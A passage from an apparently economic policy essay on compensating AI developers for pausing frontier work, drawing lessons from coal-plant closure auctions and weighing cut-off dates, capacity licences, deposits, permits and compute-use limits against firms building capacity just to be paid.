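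The difference is the profit investors expect in the future, and a developer knows more about that than the government does. The cheapest way to enlarge a claim is therefore to write a more optimistic forecast. German lignite companies had the same advantage, but a coal plant's output has a physical limit. A company that plans to build AI capable of most kinds of work could claim losses with no obvious upper bound.

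Using the share price would take the forecast out of the developer's hands, but the price would respond to the offer. Suppose a firm would be worth V if it never closed, and the government promises to buy it at its market price P plus a premium of 20%. If closure would come soon and has a probability of q, investors will pay:

P = (1 − q)V + 1.2qP

which gives P = (1 − q)V / (1 − 1.2q). With a 40% chance of closure, the shares trade at 15% more than V. With an 80% chance, they trade at five times V, because most of what investors are buying is the right to sell to the government. Other firms would find it easier to raise money on the same hope.

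Developers could also enlarge their claims by signing contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay $630 billion under seven contracts for computing capacity, according to Tully, and it cannot cancel about $441 billion of this. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic signed these contracts to grow, when no payment scheme existed. But a developer that expects compensation for bills it can't avoid during a pause will be less careful about what it signs.

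Suppose a developer is considering a $10 billion contract for computing capacity. It expects to earn $10.5 billion from the capacity, or only $2 billion if a pause begins, and it puts the chance of a pause at 20%. Without compensation, it would earn $8.8 billion on average, less than the contract costs, so it turns the contract down. By the investment rule, a promised payment of $6 billion if a pause began would be just enough to change its mind. If the government instead promised to cover the full $8 billion gap between the contract's cost and the reduced earnings, the developer would receive $10.4 billion on average. It would sign the contract with little money up front, and the supplier would build the data centre.

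### Which firms would respond most

A leading developer and a struggling one could pay the same amount for a data centre but expect very different profits from it. The example below uses Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for the building cost and assumes a 30% chance of early closure. The profit figures are invented.

| $ billion | Leading developer | Middling firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost | 38 | 38 | 38 |
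| Profit over a full life | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| Profit before an early closure | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Value with no payment | 48 | 33.6 | 28.8 |
| Smallest payment that leads the firm to build | None needed | 14.7 | 30.7 |

The leading developer builds whether or not anyone promises to pay. The middling firm responds most to a promised payment. Like project A, it builds if the payment covers only about half of its forgone profit. The weak firm, like project B, builds only if the government pays more than its forgone profit of $24 billion.

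The leading developers' behaviour so far fits the first column. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI, and neither company has had any prospect of a closure payment. A payment might still lead them to rewrite forecasts or keep old models, because doing so costs little.

Lenders would respond too, and the financing of Anthropic's chips gives some idea of how. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion that investors committed to lend for the purchase of Google chips for Anthropic's use. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected part, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not protect. The gap is partly because the protected lenders get their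 money back first, but it still suggests that a believable promise to compensate owners for a pause would make loans cheaper. Cutting the interest rate on a $30 billion loan by one percentage point saves $300 million a year, which would make some extra data centres worth building even if the government never closed any.

The same article lists five data centre projects for Anthropic's use, with combined debts of about $15.2 billion. The companies behind them include TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8. Owners like these could gain a lot from a buyout if their tenants left. If a data centre owed $3 billion but would sell for only $2.5 billion, its shareholders would get nothing from a sale, but $500 million from a closure payment of $3.5 billion. They would have good reason to keep it open while the government decided, as some owners of loss-making coal plants may have done. They would have less reason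 to build another, unless lenders were willing to bear most of the risk.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value in two months. If data centres also lost value, more of their owners would welcome a buyout. But falling share prices don't show that data centres have lost value, and Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range during the slump.

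While demand for computing is strong, developers that fall behind can also rent out their data centres instead of surrendering their chips for payment. xAI built its Colossus data centres to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Clawdbytes (2026). Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, so surrendering its chips at $20,000 per H100 equivalent would bring in $6 billion. That is less than half of one year's maximum rent, although the rent also covers part of Colossus 2. xAI would have no good reason to accept unless it expected rents to collapse.

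A flat payment per firm or per model would appeal most to developers with little revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A payment that hardly mattered to Anthropic could exceed everything a smaller developer expected to earn. People might also start new firms to collect the payment.

### How AI differs from coal power

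A developer paid to delete a model could keep a copy, unlike a company paid to close a power plant. Anyone who had stolen or downloaded the weights could keep one too. The payer would have to trust the developer or inspect its computers. Even an honest developer could train a similar model again, usually at a lower cost because it already knows which methods work.

AI capacity is also harder to observe than coal capacity. The Bundesnetzagentur knew the size of every coal plant in its auctions, but Epoch AI could only estimate that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. At $20,000 per H100, the gap between those figures is $30 billion. A developer could move chips between research and serving customers, or between subsidiaries, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had expanded to claim a larger payment.

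Paused AI capacity can return quickly. Owners needed a new law, fuel and crews to bring a dozen German coal units back into the market during the 2022 energy crisis. A developer could probably restart idle chips within days.

AI developers also differ from power stations because much of their advantage lies in what their researchers know, which the researchers can take with them if they leave. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that researchers at a paused laboratory may join its competitors and speed them up. It suggests giving them other projects or several years of paid leave so that they stay. At an assumed $2 million each per year, paying 1,000 researchers to stay would cost $2 billion a year, far less than it costs to idle a gigawatt of chips. One reader replied that this would help only until new people learned the same skills. Researchers could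 also leave to found a firm that qualifies for its own payment.

### Chips that keep arriving during a pause

Germany banned new coal plants, so the capacity it was paying to close could only shrink. The stock of AI chips would probably grow during a pause on training, because customers would still want to use existing models and manufacturers would still have orders to fill. A pause that began now, for example, would not cancel deliveries of the Google chips for Anthropic. The chips are arriving in about 16 stages, and Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out around $24 billion for them by summer 2027.

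Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a payment for idle chips also covered new ones, and capacity kept growing at that rate, a bill of $10 billion in the first year would rise to $26 billion in the second and $68 billion in the third. The prospect of payment would speed up growth by removing the main risk of buying chips that the owner might not be allowed to use.

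The growth in computing capacity also makes a long pause easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that leads in AI and a rival six months behind, and assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, faster than Epoch AI's figure. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years in, it would need less than six, because it would have many more chips. In the paper's main example, after about 19 months, monitoring the agreement costs more than it is worth to the two countries.

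Gan's numbers describe a scenario and depend heavily on its assumptions, but the problem is general. If a payer funds only a halt to training, the pause gets less secure over time, and firms can use the money to buy more chips. Under Gan's assumptions, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. After a two-year pause, firms would have 16 times as much computing power and could resume research at four times the earlier speed. The payer would lose some of the delay soon after the pause ended.

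### Would a paid pause strengthen the largest developers?

Critics worry that even an unpaid slowdown would entrench the leading developers just as others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The economist Francesco Bianchi said it was convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze, according to The Executive Brief. Paying firms to pause would add to this concern. If the government compensated them for forgone profit, the most successful would receive the most, and they could spend it on chips and staff for when the pause ended. A start-up with a promising idea but no revenue might get nothing and still have to stop.

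The effect depends on which firms have to stop. If only the leaders paused, smaller firms could catch up. In Gan's model, the rival makes about four-fifths of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer but still catches up. If every firm had to stop at its current level, the leaders would keep their advantage for the whole pause and collect the largest payments. They might also gain customers who wanted the best model available and no longer had a reason to wait for a competitor's next one.

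If smaller firms could keep working while the government paid their larger competitors to stop, they would expand to win those competitors' customers, whether or not they expected to be paid themselves. If the pause applied to everyone and the payment depended on size, smaller firms would have reason to grow before it started. In both cases, the payments would increase AI capacity at firms not yet at the frontier.

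Paying the leaders more isn't necessarily unfair, since they also lose more. The higher payment would be harder to defend if they were asking for a pause anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A firm that believes this may need money less than it needs a guarantee that its rivals will stop.

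### Would the race matter more than the payment?

One reply to all these worries is that closure payments could not affect what developers build, because developers are competing for something worth far more. Axios described a consensus among American AI leaders that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's share prospectus suggests similar pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

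For the leading developers, this is probably right. Suppose a developer thinks another $38 billion data centre would raise its chance of winning a $2 trillion market by three percentage points. That extra chance is worth $60 billion, so the developer will build whatever the government offers. But by the same reasoning, it would refuse to close the data centre for less than about $60 billion. When competition is strong enough that developers would build regardless of the payment, a modest payment won't persuade them to stop either. A government could then pay much more, which would bring back the incentive to build, or stop all the rivals together, which would reduce what each of them loses.

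The reply is much weaker for firms that have little chance of winning. Data centre owners with no tenant and dealers in used chips aren't racing anyone. Even a leading developer in the race could still collect $500 million for a variant that cost it $100,000, because doing so would not slow its other work.

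## Which rules would keep firms from building for the payment?

The most useful protection would be a cut-off date that firms don't expect, combined with a limit on new capacity. The cut-off date would stop owners from being paid for new chips, and the limit would stop them from using payments for old chips to buy replacements. A government would need to know who owns which chips to enforce either rule. If it wants every leading developer to stop frontier research at once, letting them keep earning from existing models would probably work better than paying them through an auction.

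Under the investment rule, a firm builds when (1 − q)R + q(r + S) is at least K. Most of the rules below lower S, the closure payment, at least for new assets. Others raise K, the building cost, or reduce R, the profit from an asset that stays open.

### Cut-off dates

A cut-off date sets S to zero for anything built after it. This is enough to stop project A, the hypothetical power plant, only if the government can close the plant without paying.

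For AI, a law announced in March might cover only chips that firms had installed by the previous December. The date has to come before the announcement because a firm can buy chips much faster than it can build a power plant. Chemical firms had a year or more to raise the output that determined their HFC-23 credits, and some may have done so. If politicians had already debated payments for months, the date would have to be even earlier, and firms that had bought chips after that date for ordinary reasons would complain.

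Owners might also pass off new chips as old ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that they locate existing stockpiles and require new chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location, without which the chips would not work. This would help with later schemes, but a cut-off date makes the older chips eligible, and those lack the devices. Scher and colleagues propose finding the older chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough.

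Rules are easier to write for models because there are still few enough large ones for a government to list by name. A variant made to collect the payment would not be on the list.

However, a cut-off date would not stop developers from replacing the chips they sell. A developer that sold an old H100 to the government for $18,000 could still replace it with newer chips for $11,200, even though the newer chips would not qualify for payment.

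### Limits on new capacity

Germany dealt with replacement by banning new coal plants. A ban on new AI chips would cost far more, because demand for computing is growing while demand for coal power was shrinking. A government could instead sell a limited number of licences to install chips. The price of a licence would add to K. If a licence for an H100's worth of performance cost $7,000, the developer above would need $18,200 to replace its chip, slightly more than it had received.

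Licences would be easier to enforce if most chips were in large data centres. *The Closing Window* suggests limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead.

AI firms might keep unused licences if they expected the government to buy them back later, as boat owners sometimes do with fishing permits. Licences that lapse after a few months without use would prevent most of this. A national limit could also lead firms to build abroad, where they would get no closure payment but would not need one if customers were willing to rent the chips.

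### Payment based on past use

A scheme could base payments on how much computing a firm did in an earlier year rather than on the chips it owns. A firm would then earn nothing for chips it bought to collect the payment and never used.

If the payment depends on how much a chip was used in a given year, that year has to end before anyone hears of the scheme. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 runs for 7,000 hours a year and costs $5,000 to power and house, or about $0.71 an hour. A payment of $20,000 for a year's use is $2.86 an hour. If owners heard of the scheme before the year ended, one with no customers could run meaningless calculations and collect four times what they cost.

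Auditors would have to check the records. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that companies receiving public money prove some of their claims with audited utility invoices, and that a company's own statement should not count. Electricity bills would help here too, because they would show whether a data centre had stood idle, though not whether its chips had done anything worthwhile.

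### Caps that fall over time

A cap on bids limits S directly, but it would have to fall by about a third each year to match the falling cost of chips if they keep improving at the recent rate. Frontier Economics suggested regularly reviewing Germany's coal caps or linking them to the electricity prices that traders expected. An AI scheme could link its cap to the price of the cheapest new chip, which would be safer than setting a schedule years in advance. But if rents rose while chip prices fell, owners would stop selling, as coal plant owners did in 2022.

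A falling cap also discourages owners from waiting to sell, provided it falls fast enough. Suppose a chip will earn $9,000 a year for two more years, and the cap is $18,000 this year and $12,000 next year. The owner would get $21,000 by running the chip for a year and then selling it, but only $18,000 by selling now. Selling now would bring in more only if next year's cap were below $9,000.

Frontier Economics suggests menu bids as another way to reduce waiting. In a single auction, each owner names a price for each of several closing dates, and the government picks the cheapest combination that meets its target. A developer halfway through a large training run might ask for $5 billion to stop now and $2 billion to stop in six months. The developer would then have no reason to skip the auction just because one date was inconvenient.

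### Paying for unrecovered cost

The government could refund only the part of the building cost, K, that the owner has not yet earned back. If the owner has earned r, the payment is K − r. An owner who closes early therefore receives K in total, which just covers the building cost, so a firm builds only if R is at least K.

For project A, this refund is $70 million, compared with $90 million for forgone profit. The plant is still worth $112 million to its owner, so the firm builds it. Project B's refund is $77.5 million, which is more than its forgone profit, but the plant is worth only $94 million, so the firm doesn't build it. The firm therefore makes the same decisions as it would under full compensation. To keep it from building project A, the government would have to refund less than $40 million, or about 57% of the unrecovered cost.

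This rule relies on invoices and past earnings instead of forecasts, which an AI developer could inflate almost without limit. The developer could still inflate its costs by overpaying a sister company, or record its earnings in another subsidiary so that it appeared to have recovered less of its costs. A successful developer would also refuse the offer if it could, because it expects to make much more in profit than it paid for its chips. The rule therefore suits an order to close better than a voluntary scheme.

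In *Payments for Closure*, Riesz, Noone and MacGill (2013) consider a narrower payment for Australian coal plants that would cover part of the cost of cleaning up the site. Owners would get nothing for future profits, so they would have little reason to stay open waiting for the money. But investors in new plants would expect the government to pay for their clean-up too, and would give that cost less weight when deciding whether to build. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be the cost of ending contracts for computing capacity. If the government covered that cost, the developer would have less reason to insist on a right to cancel. Covering only contracts signed before the cut-off date would avoid this.

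### A date when payment ends

Riesz and colleagues describe a cycle in which each closure payment leads the remaining owners to expect another, so they become more reluctant to close without one. They thought Australia's talks with coal plant owners might already have had this effect, although nobody was paid. They argue that only an unmistakable announcement that payments are over can break the cycle, and that the longer a government waits, the stronger the announcement must be.

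The government can also pay less for early closures if it announces a date after which owners must close without compensation. The chip with two years left would earn $18,000, so its owner wants at least that much to shut it down. If all such chips must shut down without compensation after one year, the chip can earn only $9,000, and its owner will accept anything above that. An owner who thinks there is only an even chance that the government will enforce the date will want $13,500.

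Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, considers combining paid and forced closure one of three keys to a successful coal auction. But the threat of forced closure has to reach the owners whose closures matter. Germany ordered the oldest coal plants to close, so owners of newer ones had little to fear. The same rule for AI would remove the oldest, least useful chips first. Starting with the largest training clusters would put more pressure on frontier developers to sell early.

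The main weakness is time inconsistency. When the date arrives, the government may find that a developer is too important to close without the developer's consent, and so offer it more money. A date written into law with support from both main parties is harder to abandon than a minister's promise. The date must also hold up against any legal duty to compensate.

### Making the remaining firms pay

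In *Brown coal exit*, Jotzo and Mazouz (2015) proposed that Australian coal plants bid for closure payments and that the plants left open pay the winner, each in proportion to its carbon dioxide emissions. The government's own attempt to buy closures had already failed. Jotzo and Mazouz argued that their scheme could stop plants from staying open in the hope of payment.

In The Conversation's *Farewell to brown coal without tears*, Jotzo and Mazouz explain that owners would bid less than in an ordinary auction because those whose plants lose have to pay. Electricity customers would eventually bear the cost through higher prices, though Jotzo and Mazouz expected the increase to be small and temporary.

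An AI version could charge the remaining developers in proportion to their computing power. For example, a government might want one of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to stop frontier work for a year. If Alder won with a bid to stop for $8 billion, Birch and Cedar would cover the payment. Birch, with a quarter of their combined chips, would pay $2 billion, and Cedar would pay the other $6 billion.

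| $ billion, except chips | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (million H100 equivalents) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Forgone profit from stopping | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Transfer if only Alder stops | +8 | −2 | −6 |
| Payment received if all stop | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Contribution if all stop | 7.2 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| Net transfer if all stop | −1.2 | +2.8 | −1.6 |

Alder would have accepted less than the $6 billion in profit it gave up by closing. If Birch had won with a $10 billion bid, Alder would have had to pay a quarter of that, or $2.5 billion. Staying open was therefore worth only $3.5 billion to Alder, and any larger payment for closing would have left it better off.

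In the investment rule, the contribution reduces R, but the effect on building is fairly weak in this example. If Cedar had installed another million H100 equivalents beforehand, its contribution would have risen from $6 billion to $6.4 billion, or $400 for each one added. That is less than a tenth of the cost of even the cheapest new chips. The rule also leaves S in place for the winner. Project B, which a payment of $140 million made worth building, would still be worth building unless staying open meant a contribution of about $32 million or more. Industry funding therefore still needs a cap.

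The scheme fails if all three developers must stop at once, because no firm is left to pay. The government could still make them contribute from their savings, but they would only pass money among themselves. Birch would gain $2.8 billion at the expense of the other two, and the industry would still lose $36 billion. Stopping them one at a time doesn't solve this either. After Alder exits, Cedar could pay for Birch's exit, but no firm would then be left to pay for Cedar's.

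Closing one coal plant is useful even if others stay open. Jotzo and Mazouz estimated that closing one of Victoria's dirtier plants would save 2–7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, after allowing for extra output elsewhere. But stopping Alder might achieve very little if Cedar, which has three times as many chips, took over its customers and carried on.

### Deposits

Another way to avoid using public money is to make owners pay a deposit. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit on a new model and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set time. Their example is Michigan's bottle deposit, under which people returned 95% of bottles after the first year.

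The same approach would suit chips. A buyer might pay a $10,000 deposit on each new chip and get the money back when inspectors saw the chip destroyed. This would give the owner a reason to surrender the chip at the end of its life but no reason to buy one for the refund, since the refund is the owner's own money. Nobody paid a deposit on existing chips, so a government could use closure payments for chips installed before the cut-off date and deposits for those installed afterwards.

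### Repayment after a restart

A contract could require a developer to return the money if it restarts the system. The AI Now Institute recommends similar penalties, including repayment with interest and a ban on future support, for companies that repeatedly break the conditions of public support.

Requiring developers to repay the money with interest if they restart may not be enough to deter them. If a developer took $10 billion to stop for five years and restarted after two, it would owe about $11 billion at 5% interest. It would still restart if doing so would earn it $14 billion. The contract would need to add a penalty of more than $3 billion to the repayment, and the government would need a way to collect from a firm that might have spent the money or gone bankrupt. Paying in yearly instalments is safer because the government can stop paying if the developer restarts.

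Key staff are harder to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But if a contract made the developer repay $10 billion when its researchers restarted the work elsewhere, those researchers could each ask for a large sum just to stay. California, where many of them work, also does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

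It may be better to pay the researchers directly for each year they stay out of frontier work. Paying 10,000 people the $2 million a year assumed earlier would cost $20 billion a year. A cut-off date would matter here too, because without one students would have a strong reason to train as frontier researchers.

### Destroying or storing what the government has paid for

Paying firms to store chips rather than destroy them makes it cheaper to build for the payment, because the owner gets the chips back. If new chips lose 30% of their value each year, a firm that buys $11,200 of them for a storage scheme will have chips worth $7,840 after a year. It would lose $3,360, so any yearly payment above that would make the purchase profitable, ignoring interest and warehouse costs. If the scheme required the firm to destroy the chips, it would lose the whole $11,200.

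Destruction also makes a restart much slower. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that kept its chips might be able to break an agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips, because running existing models is valuable and they expect strong monitoring to be enough. The AI Futures Project also worries about stockpiled computing power, so its longer scenario includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

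Stored assets can also discourage other firms from building. Riesz and colleagues note that a mothballed power plant deters investment in new plants because it can return faster and more cheaply than a newcomer can build. Stored AI chips might similarly make a start-up's investors nervous. This would help a government trying to limit new capacity, but it would also favour the firms that the government paid to stop.

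Either method would work less well for model weights, because the developer could keep a hidden copy. A payer that wanted certainty would do better to control the chips needed to run the model.

### Tradeable permits

A government could cap total AI computing, lower the cap each year and require firms to hold permits for the computing they use. Srivastav and Zaehringer describe a version for coal in which plants need a permit for each tonne they burn. The least efficient plants would have to buy permits from the others or close. If the government sold the permits, it would collect money instead of spending it. No new plant could earn a closure payment, and anyone who built one would face the extra cost of permits.

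The method of handing out permits is crucial. Bornstein and Bedi describe an approach called grandfathering, which gives each firm free permits according to its past use:

A = γH

H is the firm's past use, A is its allowance, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the total. With γ at 0.8, a firm that used 100 million chip-hours gets permits for 80 million. It can sell them all if it stops, so free permits work much like a closure payment from other firms. An extra chip-hour costs $0.71. If this year's use counts towards next year's allowance, that chip-hour also earns the firm 0.8 of a permit, so running chips only to earn permits is profitable once a permit sells for more than about $0.89. The years that determine H must therefore be over before the government announces the scheme, as with payments for past use.

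Bornstein and Bedi want permits to make AI more efficient, which would reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which arguably found more efficient methods because American export controls limited its access to chips. Such efficiency gains would be a serious drawback if the government wanted to slow AI down. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the total computation allowed shrank by 20% a year, developers could still build more capable models every year. The total would have to shrink by two-thirds a year to keep capabilities level, unless the government also restricted research on efficiency.

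The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would require permits to produce computing hardware and robots, rather than to use them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how countries would cap their total production, sell permits to the highest bidders and share the revenue among citizens. Companies could trade the permits freely. According to the paper, this charge would be harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware, because companies would pay before they built anything. However, firms that expected the permits would have a reason to buy hardware before the rules took effect. The plan would also slow growth rather than shrink the total, since production could still quadruple each year.

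Ordinary consumer chips could be a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under the plan, governments might have to act if production of consumer hardware was on course to reach about double its current level. Governments could then require permits for consumer chips too, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI.

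### Letting developers keep their revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed limits on how developers use their chips. A developer might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It would keep earning money from its existing models, so there would be much less lost profit to compensate.

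The publication requirement is meant to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. A developer that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to share the improvements with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a lower share, such as 5%, and raise it once the rules were working.

Under this proposal, nobody would build a data centre just to be paid for closing it. A developer that wanted another gigawatt for frontier research would need 20 gigawatts in total, costing about $760 billion, and would have to find customers for 14 of them. If every developer had to sell that much computing at once, prices would probably fall, which would make expansion even less attractive.

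But because the limit is a percentage, a developer can do more research as its total computing power grows. If it had been spending half its computing power on making models more capable, a 5% limit would cut that research to a tenth. If its computing power then grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, the research would return to its old level in less than two and a half years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities research would. On that assumption, the developer would regain its old rate of progress in about 20 months. An absolute limit on research computing would remove this reward for growing.

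Developers could also disguise research as sales. An outside company might rent a developer's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would give auditors the same access that employees have, and it also suggests interviewing whistleblowers. Auditors would need to look closely at customers that the developer partly owned.

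An alternative in the same proposal would let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research, with no rule about chips. It would not reward a firm for having more chips or models. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which is harder than measuring how many chips are serving customers.

### Auctions with few bidders

An auction lowers prices only if bidders think they could lose. If Alder, Birch and Cedar know one another's costs and the government wants one of them to stop, Alder can ask for almost $10 billion, because Birch won't accept less than $10 billion. If the government wants two to stop, Alder and Birch can each ask for almost $20 billion. The government would then pay almost $40 billion for closures that cost the two firms $16 billion in profit. If all three must stop, no bidder can lose, and each can ask for the highest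 amount the government will allow.

Srivastav and Zaehringer conclude that auctions will not work where a few firms own most of the plants. Germany negotiated with its lignite companies for this reason. AI auctions could realistically face the same problem, since Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly. Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest other incentives for scrapping or converting plants. In Chile, for example, owners who scrapped a coal plant could get a loan to build renewable energy. A government might similarly offer AI developers low-interest loans to convert training clusters for other work, though leading developers can already borrow easily.

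An auction would also tend to pay the wrong firm. The developer willing to accept the least money probably has the weakest prospects, so stopping it would do little to slow the most advanced AI work. Ranking bids by cost per chip would favour larger developers, but it would also reward firms for owning more chips, much as Germany's ranking rewarded plants for higher emissions.

Buying chips instead of paying firms to stop would bring in more bidders, since cloud companies, data centre owners and universities also own chips. However, *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chips in a few large data centres, which makes them easier to track but leaves fewer owners to compete in an auction. With so few owners, a fixed price below the cost of a new chip would be simpler than an auction and harder to manipulate.

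| Rule | Response it blocks | Information a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Buying chips or making model variants to qualify | Who owned which chips on that date, and a list of existing models |
| Limit on new capacity | Replacing surrendered chips | Sales and locations of new chips, including those abroad |
| Payment for past use | Buying chips and leaving them idle | Audited computing and electricity records from before the announcement |
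| Falling bid cap | Buying new chips as they get cheaper, and waiting for a later round | Current chip prices and the profits of existing owners |
| Refund of unrecovered cost | Exaggerating future profits | Invoices and past earnings, including those of related companies |
| Date when payment ends | Staying open for a later offer | Which assets are still running |
| Industry funding | Bidding high or waiting, when only some firms must stop | Each remaining firm's computing power |
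| Deposit on new chips | Buying chips for the refund | Deposits paid and proof of destruction |
| Repayment after a restart | Taking the money and resuming work | Training activity and where key staff work |
| Destruction of chips | Getting the asset back after payment | Inspectors present at the destruction |
| Shrinking permit total | Expanding in the hope of a buyout, if the government sells the permits | All large-scale computing, and how fast efficiency is improving |
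| Limits on research computing | Building data centres to have them closed | How each developer uses its chips, and who its customers are |
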